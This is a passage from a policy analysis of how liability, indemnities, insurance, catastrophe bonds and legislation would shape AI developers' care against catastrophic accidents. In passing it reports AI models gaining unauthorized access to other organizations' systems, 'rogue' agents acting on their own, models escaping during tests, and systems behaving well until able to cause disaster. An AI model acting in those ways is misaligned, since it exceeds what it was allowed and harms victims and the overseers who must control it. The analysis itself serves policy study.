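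It could also lead developers to hide the accidents. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harms. He finds this especially worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover what their systems might do. Anthropic told investors that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, the sort of incident that might lead to large punitive damages under Weil's rule. A company that expected to pay billions for such an admission would search less hard for incidents and say less about them.

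Ramakrishnan considers several remedies. Legislatures could increase damages for developers that fail to disclose a harm or employ independent investigators, and could make directors personally liable if a catastrophe follows. He doubts these would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks in advance and to let outsiders check that they do.

He also raises the problem that a developer expecting to lose a ruinous lawsuit has little left to protect. Its best chance of survival may be to release a more powerful model quickly and hope to earn enough to pay the judgment. Large punitive awards could make this problem worse. If the firm with $5 billion faced a $9.5 billion award for a near miss, it could become more reckless until the case was over.

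These objections weaken Weil's proposal most for the catastrophes that are least like everyday failures. His rule could help a great deal if a system capable of causing a disaster would first cause many small harms of the same kind, but it would help much less if the system behaved well until it had the opportunity to cause a disaster.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would keep the ordinary rules on damages, but if a developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Insurance companies in each American state already do something similar through guaranty associations, which pay policyholders' claims when a member company fails.

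Friedman would give riskier developers larger shares of the bill, using a formula based on figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses formulas to set what banks pay. But computing power and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so a developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share unless the formula also accounted for its precautions.

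The proposal would not directly make the firm with $5 billion more careful. It would still lose $5 billion in a catastrophe, so it would still spend $16 million a year on care. But its rivals would now face an expected bill of about $190 million a year for its accidents. If they could get it to spend another $30 million on care, that bill would fall to less than $10 million, so they would save money even if they paid for all the extra care.

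But they would need to know what the firm was doing, and AI developers guard their technical secrets closely. Friedman hopes they would agree on common safety practices and outside audits, with an antitrust exemption if necessary. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete. Reactor owners, who share the cost of accidents, learned to inspect one another but also helped keep one another's secrets.

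One worry is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's best answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has used up everything it has. He hesitates over this because the bankruptcy of a leading developer could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. He suggests that rivals could instead start paying above a fixed sum, perhaps as a loan that the responsible developer must repay.

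A lower threshold could make a catastrophe more likely. If the rivals started paying after the first $2 billion and did not ask for the money back, the firm with $5 billion would have only $2 billion to lose, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Friedman replies that the rivals would then watch the firm more closely. That is plausible, but it gives up an existing incentive for monitoring that may never happen.

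The rivals might also be unable to pay. Investors could lose confidence in every AI developer after an AI catastrophe, just when the industry needed to raise money for the victims. Friedman also acknowledges that his rule works only if courts find developers liable.

### An indemnity with a price

Trout's 2024 proposal is the most relevant to the dispute because it is an indemnity. The state would cover the damages from AI disasters too large to insure, but every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. If the fee reflected the risk, a developer would save money by being careful, even though it would never pay damages.

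If the fee equaled the expected harm, the firm with $5 billion would pay $1 billion a year with no care and $10 million with efficient care, so it would choose efficient care. A flat fee would give it no reason to take any care.

The fee is hard to set. Trout would have the government estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, he proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks respondents both for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. Respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, those who expect most others to answer honestly earn the most by doing the same. The government could also leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

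Fees based on expert opinion could be wrong by a factor of five or more, even if the experts are honest. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth put it at 25 percent or more.

A rough fee could still do better than liability does now. If experts estimated the danger at a tenth of its true level, the firm would pay a tenth of the correct fee. It would spend $23 million a year on care, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.1 percent, half of what it is under liability. The firm with $5 billion can pay for only a twentieth of the harm, so any fee that charges for more than a twentieth of the true risk gives it a stronger incentive to take care than damages do.

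This holds only if the fee falls when the firm takes more care, and Trout's plan is least convincing on this point. He recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Unless the experts also judged each developer's precautions, a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model. Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees for the same flaw.

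Weil and Trout disagree mainly about when to estimate the risk. Weil is skeptical of charging for AI risk in advance because nobody can yet tell how dangerous a system is when a developer deploys it, and a simple tax on large models would charge careful and careless developers alike. He would rather wait until a system has failed in a way that reveals the risk. Trout would accept a less informed estimate to charge every developer, including those whose systems never show warning signs. Probably only Trout's approach could work for risks that come without warning. It could even charge for the risk of human extinction, after which the state could not compensate anyone.

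### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Governments already use two simpler rules for hazardous activities. They can require an operator to own a minimum amount of assets, or to carry insurance.

Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement keeps out operators with little to lose but does not make those who meet it more careful. A $40 billion requirement would exclude the firm with $5 billion and would not change how the firm with $40 billion behaves. A requirement might also keep out operators whose work is worth the risk, so the best requirement in Shavell's model is lower than the full harm. In practice, owners might put more money into the firm to meet the requirement, which would give it more to lose and so make it more careful.

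Compulsory insurance can increase care if the insurer can observe how careful the operator is. Shavell describes a person with $100,000 who can make an accident 0.1 percentage points less likely. Without insurance, that reduction is worth $100 to the person. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the same reduction would lower the premium by $500. When the insurer cannot observe care, a minimum asset requirement may be better because it does not create moral hazard.

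Weil would combine insurance with his punitive damages. Regulators would set the cover a system needed according to its dangerous capabilities, and the developer could deploy it only if an insurer agreed to provide that cover or investors put up the money instead. Founders who do not believe in the danger would therefore have to persuade someone more cautious. But Weil says policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so most of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe would remain uninsured.

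Insurers' withdrawal from covering AI risks is another obstacle. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. If these exclusions continue, a law requiring AI developers to carry insurance could amount to a ban unless the government also helped create an insurer.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

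Governments have relied on insurers before to make a new technology safer, with poor results. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand the market for insurance against hacking. The department hoped insurers would learn which defenses worked and offer discounts to companies that used them.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why this mostly did not happen. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also could not easily tell how well a company protected itself. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly.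 More thorough inspections would have cost money and driven customers to less demanding competitors.

Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security saved the company little. The lawyers insurers provided sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks by keeping investigators from recording what had gone wrong, because victims might use the information in court.

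Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI. In the illustration, mandatory insurance could make the firm less careful than it would be with no insurance. If the law forced the firm with $5 billion to insure against the full $100 billion, and the premium depended only on its revenue, the firm would take no more care than it would under a free indemnity.

Trout thinks a different kind of insurance market could avoid this. He would require only the few leading developers to insure, and only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would encourage them to use a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual they owned together, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. An insurer without competitors would not lose customers by inspecting them thoroughly, and with only a handful of customers, it could afford to send engineers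 to each one.

This answers the objections about competition and expertise better than the one about data. Even an excellent inspector would have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits and reports of AI harms now. The United States passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks only in 2022, ten years after the meeting on cyber insurance. Reports of AI harms would also help the insurer that Trout wants.

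### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers sometimes pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by issuing catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and earn a high return each year, but they lose some or all of the money if the disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for AI. The developer would pay the investors' return, which would be higher if an independent index rated its safety practices as poor. After a catastrophe, the investors' money would help compensate victims.

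Reti and Weil estimate that five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half a percent of the harm from a $100 billion accident. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still leave at least 95 percent of the harm uncovered.

The bonds could increase care by more than the amount of cover suggests, because investors demand several times the expected loss. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a return of 10 to 14 percent. If halving the risk also halved a developer's $10 million payment, the developer would save $5 million a year. A firm with an extra $500 million at stake would gain the same amount from halving a 2 percent risk. The bonds would therefore deter about as much as another $500 million in assets, and less if only part of the return depended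 on safety. For the firm with $5 billion, the full effect would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 0.2 percent to about 0.18 percent.

The index would face the same difficulty as Trout's experts and the cyber insurers, because somebody has to judge how safe a developer is before anything goes wrong. Investors would at least lose their own money if they judged badly. Reti and Weil add that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

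### What would survive a free indemnity

Most of these rules depend on liability and would stop working if the state paid all damages from the first dollar without charging for it. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance will probably not work without liability. An insurer that will never have to pay a claim has no reason to charge for risk or to inspect anyone.

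| Rule | Effect of a free indemnity for all damages |
|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer no longer pays them, unless the indemnity excludes punitive damages |
| Rivals cover what a developer cannot pay | Nothing remains for rivals to pay, so they have no financial reason to watch one another |
| Indemnity with a risk-based fee | Removing the fee removes the incentive |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to monitor |
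| Minimum assets | Still keeps out poor firms, but damages no longer threaten the assets of those that qualify |
| Compulsory catastrophe bonds | Can survive if a measurable event triggers payment; may fail if payment depends on damages the developer owes |

The exception for punitive damages could make a large difference. If the state paid all compensation but left the firm with $5 billion to pay Weil's charge for near misses, the firm would still bear $95 billion of the $100 billion risk in advance, and would spend almost as much on care as without the indemnity. But juries would have to keep hearing these cases, because if the state settled every claim quickly to help the victims, no court would decide how close the accident had come to a catastrophe.

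Catastrophe bonds could still work under an indemnity because their payout doesn't have to depend on a court. Reti and Weil suggest paying out when, for example, an AI system gains access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. The developer's annual payments could still depend on its safety, regardless of who compensated the victims. A developer with a free indemnity would have little reason to issue these bonds, so the government would have to require them.

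On a government project, a charge for risk works only if it comes out of the contractor's profit. If the government reimburses the contractor's fees and premiums, the contractor has no reason to reduce them. The contractor in the earlier example earns $400 million a year. If its work could cause the $100 billion accident, the $1 billion fee for taking no care would be more than twice that. The contractor would lose money by being careless, even if it owned almost nothing and the state paid every victim.

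## What indemnifying AGI operators would do to accountability

If the state promised to pay all damages from the first dollar, different kinds of AGI operator would save different amounts. A large private developer would avoid an enormous bill. A start-up would avoid a smaller one, though the accident might still end its business. A contractor on a government project would save very little because it owns very little.

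The table applies the earlier illustration to an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The large developer could pay the damages in full, but the accident would also destroy an AI business worth $20 billion to it. The start-up still has $5 billion in assets and another $15 billion of going-concern value, and the contractor still has $400 million in cash and $2 billion in future fees. All three lose their future business whether or not the state pays the damages.

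| Operator | Could lose without an indemnity | Could lose with one | Change in yearly chance of accident | Added expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $120 billion | $20 billion | 0.008% to 0.05% | $42 million |
| Start-up | $20 billion | $15 billion | 0.05% to 0.067% | $17 million |
| Contractor | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | 0.42% to 0.5% | $83 million |

The contractor's chance of causing a catastrophe rises by only a fifth, while the large developer's rises sixfold. But the contractor was so much more dangerous to begin with that its smaller percentage increase adds twice as much expected harm as the developer's.

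The argument that an indemnity reduces safety only slightly fails for the large developer, because that company can pay. It also fails for bigger accidents. No developer could pay for a $16 trillion pandemic, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars to lose would still have a strong reason to prevent one.

The start-up's figures would be much worse if damages were the only thing that could ruin it. An indemnity would then protect all $20 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise to 1 percent. A regulator with the power to shut the firm down could prevent much of that increase.

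An indemnity would also encourage private developers to take on more dangerous work. This effect matters less on a government project, where officials have already decided to go ahead with the work.

How much the contractor still has to lose depends on those officials. If they would renew its contract after a catastrophe because nobody else could finish the project, an indemnified contractor has nothing to lose, and the chance of a catastrophe is again 1 percent. The government has sometimes been stricter. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from the Los Alamos laboratory burst in an underground storage site in New Mexico. The government cut the laboratory contractor's fee for the year by about 90 percent and later gave the contract to Triad, though the University of California, a partner in the old contractor, is also a partner in Triad.

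### Paying victims and finding out what happened

Besides deterring carelessness, a lawsuit can compensate victims, force a company to hand over its records and lead to a public ruling on who was at fault. An indemnity usually makes compensation more certain, but it can make disclosure and a public ruling less likely.

The contractor's victims would gain the most from an indemnity. Without one, they would share at most $400 million, or less than half a cent for each dollar of harm, and the start-up's victims would collect 5 cents for each dollar. The large developer's victims would be paid in full either way, so indemnifying that company would only shift the cost from its shareholders to taxpayers.

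An indemnity pays nothing if victims have no valid claim. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from some claims over defective designs. This defense applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. An AGI contractor that chose its own training methods would probably not qualify, but one that followed a detailed government design might. An indemnity would help that contractor's victims only if the contractor also gave up the defense.

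Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, shows how long payment can take. Dow Chemical and then Rockwell ran the plant under contracts in which the government indemnified them. Neighbors sued both companies in 1990 over plutonium contamination. A jury found for the neighbors in 2006, an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2010, and the companies settled for $375 million in 2016. The government covered the settlement. It had also paid for the companies' defense, which may be one reason the case lasted 26 years.

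Much of the evidence about Rocky Flats came from a criminal investigation, which began with an FBI raid in 1989. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, which was less than the bonuses it had earned for running the plant. Members of the grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, including government officials, but prosecutors refused. The public never got a full account of who was responsible, although the neighbors were eventually compensated.

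An AGI project could have the same problem, because the government would be the customer, the payer of damages and the investigator.

Governments can obtain some of this information without lawsuits. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence such as the model itself and records of what it did. An indemnity would not weaken these duties, because they would apply even if nobody sued. But a report to one government department about another department's secret project might never reach the public.

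Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes three approaches to harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their activities, and the net is a scheme that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault. An indemnity that pays everyone quickly works much like the net, so something else is needed to deter operators from causing harm and to bring out the facts.

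### Would an exposed contractor refuse an unlawful order?

Liability might also restrain the government. If victims could sue a contractor for carrying out an unlawful order, the contractor would have a reason to refuse it, and an indemnity would take that reason away. This could matter a great deal on an AGI project, because officials might want to use the system to spy on people or suppress opponents.

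American telephone companies faced this kind of choice after September 11, 2001, when the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted their help to intercept communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. Federal law allowed damages of $1,000 or more per customer, so a company that exposed 20 million customers could have faced a $20 billion claim. The law already protected any company that cooperated under a court order or a proper written certification from the attorney general.

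Several large companies helped the NSA without court orders. They had letters stating that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. Qwest refused to hand over its customers' calling records. The lawyer for its former chief executive later said it refused because the NSA had shown no warrant or other legal authority. But the companies that helped faced the same law, so liability alone cannot explain Qwest's refusal.

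In 2007 Yahoo challenged government demands for customers' data under a temporary surveillance law, even though the law gave immunity to companies that complied. Yahoo lost in 2008 and handed over the data under the threat of fines of $250,000 a day. A company can evidently have reasons other than avoiding damages to resist an order, such as its reputation or its managers' principles.

Some evidence suggests that liability made companies more cautious. When the temporary law lapsed in February 2008, senior officials told Congress that some companies had become reluctant to help. But the officials were campaigning for immunity, so they had a reason to stress this, and the companies soon resumed cooperating. A cautious company may also refuse lawful orders, which was one of the main arguments for giving them immunity.

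Congress granted the companies immunity in July 2008, while they faced dozens of lawsuits. A judge dismissed most of the suits in 2009, after the attorney general certified that the companies qualified. Because the law shielded the companies from liability, customers received nothing and no court ruled on whether the companies had acted lawfully.

Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse had proposed an alternative closer to an indemnity, which would have made the government the defendant in the companies' place. The companies would have paid nothing, but customers could still have sought damages and a public ruling. The government might still have blocked the case by claiming that the evidence was secret. The Senate rejected the proposal.

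This history only modestly supports the claim that contractors exposed to liability will refuse unlawful orders. The claim is even weaker for the contractor in the table, which would probably obey because a lawsuit could cost it $400 million, while angering its only customer could cost it $2 billion in future fees. A large developer with $100 billion at risk and many other customers would have much more reason to refuse, so indemnifying it might remove a useful restraint.

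### Where American law stands

It is unclear exactly how much liability an indemnity would remove from AI developers, because American law has not settled what they are liable for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate." But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own.

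Eastland (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be. It is also unclear how courts would divide the blame between a model's developer and the business using it.

A free indemnity would fit badly with a policy of relying on lawsuits instead of regulation. Nuclear power companies have limited liability, but they also have a strict regulator. Under this policy, neither lawsuits nor regulation would restrain an operator whose damages the government paid.

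Illinois State Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have shielded developers of the largest models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting largely on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person. According to PPC Land (2026), the bill would have protected developers unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

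For the firm with $5 billion, the shield would weaken deterrence of these disasters about as much as a free indemnity would, apart from the exception for recklessness, but under the shield victims would collect nothing. Because of the threshold, a firm could also owe $900 million for one accident and nothing for a larger one.

OpenAI backed the bill in April, arguing that differing state rules could create friction without making anyone much safer. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that intentional wrongdoing involving AI would be very hard to prove. The bill also had no way to enforce the safety plans it required. Its sponsor said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping protection, and OpenAI dropped the liability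 clause in May.

Most of the recent proposals would make developers pay more. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What a developer would owe | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Damages for harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Civil and criminal penalties if it failed to limit a model's hacking reasonably | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
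| Bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | A duty to design products to prevent catastrophes | Under negotiation, with no public text in mid-September 2026 |
| ARCH Act (Future of Life Institute) | Damages for catastrophic harm, regardless of fault | Model bill for state legislatures |

Representative Lori Trahan released the draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Market pressure protects third parties least. If Congress passed such a law, developers would expect to pay in more cases, so an indemnity would remove more of their incentive to be careful.

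Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend criminal and civil liability to hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). An indemnity that covers damages would leave the criminal penalties in place. At a hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

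The other Senate bill could protect the public even if the state paid every claim. It would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and that power does not depend on what the company could lose in court. But it would do little about accidents during training or testing, and on a government project officials would have to use it against themselves.

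The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is nearly the opposite of the Illinois bill. It sets similar thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but makes developers strictly liable above them. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. If a start-up that built on a large company's model couldn't pay, its victims could collect from the large company.

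The same model bill would cancel any contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability to someone else. It is aimed at developers who use contracts to pass the risk to their customers. The Institute for Law & AI has also urged Congress to consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnification to avoid responsibility. Neither proposal seems aimed at federal indemnities, and a state law probably could not cancel one.

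### The case for protecting developers

Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed in 2025 that developers who obtain a voluntary certification should be protected from tort claims when customers misuse their models. Private organizations, which the government would license and oversee, would inspect and certify the developers.

Granting immunity in return for certification would let specialists examine a developer before an accident, while a jury can only judge it afterward. In the illustration, liability leads the firm with $5 billion to spend $16 million a year on care. If certification reliably required $20 million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 0.2 percent to 0.14 percent, even if the firm never paid any damages. But a company that could pay the full $100 billion would already spend $46 million, so the same bargain would make it less careful. The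 bargain therefore benefits the public only if certification requires more care than liability would produce.

Certifiers might also lower their standards to win business, as cyber insurers did. The government could discourage this by withdrawing a lax certifier's license, which would end its clients' protection. And because Ball's immunity covers only misuse by customers, a developer would still face liability for a model that escaped during the developer's own tests.

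Lawmakers can also make protection from liability conditional on disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed immunity for developers of AI products used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. PYMNTS reports that developers would qualify only if they published key design specifications and a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. A developer that fears lawsuits may otherwise keep such information private. The Illinois bill also tied protection to disclosure, but its requirements were much weaker because developers could black out parts of the documents and nobody independent would check them.

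CSIS begins its case for a federal backstop by noting that insurers are withdrawing from AI. If a hospital or manufacturer cannot insure against AI losses, it may avoid even useful systems. If the backstop covered only the catastrophic losses that private insurers could not absorb, developers and insurers would still pay for ordinary accidents. It would therefore weaken deterrence far less than a backstop that covered losses from the first dollar.

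Weil, who has helped write state bills that would increase developers' liability, is skeptical of copying the nuclear model. He points out that scientists know roughly which rules prevent nuclear disasters but haven't agreed on which rules would prevent AI disasters. Without such rules, he told Politico, a government backstop would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks." His objection is strong if the backstop is free, but weaker if developers have to pay a fee that reflects their risk.

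On a government project, the best argument for an indemnity may be that it attracts better contractors. A careful, wealthy company has the most to lose from taking on dangerous work without protection, so it might refuse the work or accept it only through a subsidiary with few assets. Withholding an indemnity could therefore leave the project with a contractor that has little to lose, which would be worse than indemnifying a good one.

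DuPont's work on the Manhattan Project offers some support for this. The company built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford under a government indemnity. The government reimbursed its costs and paid it a fee of one dollar, so DuPont had almost no financial reason either to be careful or to cut corners. An AGI contractor that earned large bonuses for speed would have a financial reason to cut corners.

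### Terms that would keep the operator careful

No published proposal for a government AGI project appears to state indemnity terms. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended long contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, but did not settle who would pay for an accident. If nobody wrote special terms, officials would probably start from the standard clause for contractors, which requires little of the operator beyond a deductible.

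The most useful change would be to make the operator pay a large first share of the damages. If the start-up had to pay until its $5 billion ran out, it would be as careful as it was without the indemnity. If the large developer had to pay the first $20 billion, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 0.025 percent, which is half the chance under full cover but still three times the chance without an indemnity.

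The contractor cannot pay a large first share itself, but its parent could guarantee one. Suppose the two together had to pay the first $5 billion. Counting the $2 billion in future fees, they would stand to lose $7 billion. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would then be 0.14 percent, about a third of the 0.42 percent for a contractor with no indemnity and no guarantee. An indemnity on these terms would make the project safer and pay victims in full.

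Officials could also exclude reckless operators from the indemnity. Suppose courts would consider it reckless to spend less than $10 million a year on care. The firm with $5 billion and no other losses to fear would then spend exactly $10 million, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.37 percent. That is lower than the 1 percent under an unconditional indemnity but higher than the 0.2 percent with no indemnity. If courts could rarely establish recklessness after a disaster, the exclusion would reduce the risk by less.

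A recklessness exclusion can also hurt victims. If the state paid nothing when the operator was reckless, the people harmed by the worst conduct would be the least likely to receive full compensation. The state would do better to pay them first and then recover the money from the operator.

Recovery deters the operator only to the extent that it expects the state to collect. If the firm with $5 billion expected a 40 percent chance of losing it all to the state, it would act as if it had $2 billion at stake, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.5 percent. Officials who still needed the operator might well choose not to collect. The government could make that less likely by requiring the operator to deposit money with an independent trustee beforehand, with fixed rules for when the operator would lose it.

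Making the operator pay its own legal costs would do less good, because those costs are small and the operator could avoid most of them by conceding before it had to hand over its records. It would probably be better for the government to pay for the defense and insist on full disclosure.

Putting fees at risk suits a contractor because fees are most of what it has to lose. Suppose the government held back each year's $400 million for five years. After five years, the contractor would have $2 billion in unpaid past fees at stake as well as $2 billion in future ones. The chance of a catastrophe would be 0.25 percent, compared with 0.5 percent under an indemnity without this term. The contractor would want a higher fee in return for waiting, but that might be a cheap way to reduce the risk. The terms would also have to limit rewards for speed, so that the contractor didn't gain more by rushing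 than it risked by being careless.

These payments would not ensure that the public learned what went wrong. The indemnity could require the operator to preserve its records and cooperate with an independent inquiry, even after the state had paid every victim. It could also exclude liability for following orders that the contractor knew were unlawful, as long as the state still paid the victims and recovered the money afterward. When Congress protected the telephone companies in 2008, it also ordered inspectors general to review the surveillance program. They published an unclassified report a year later, though much of what they found stayed secret until 2015.
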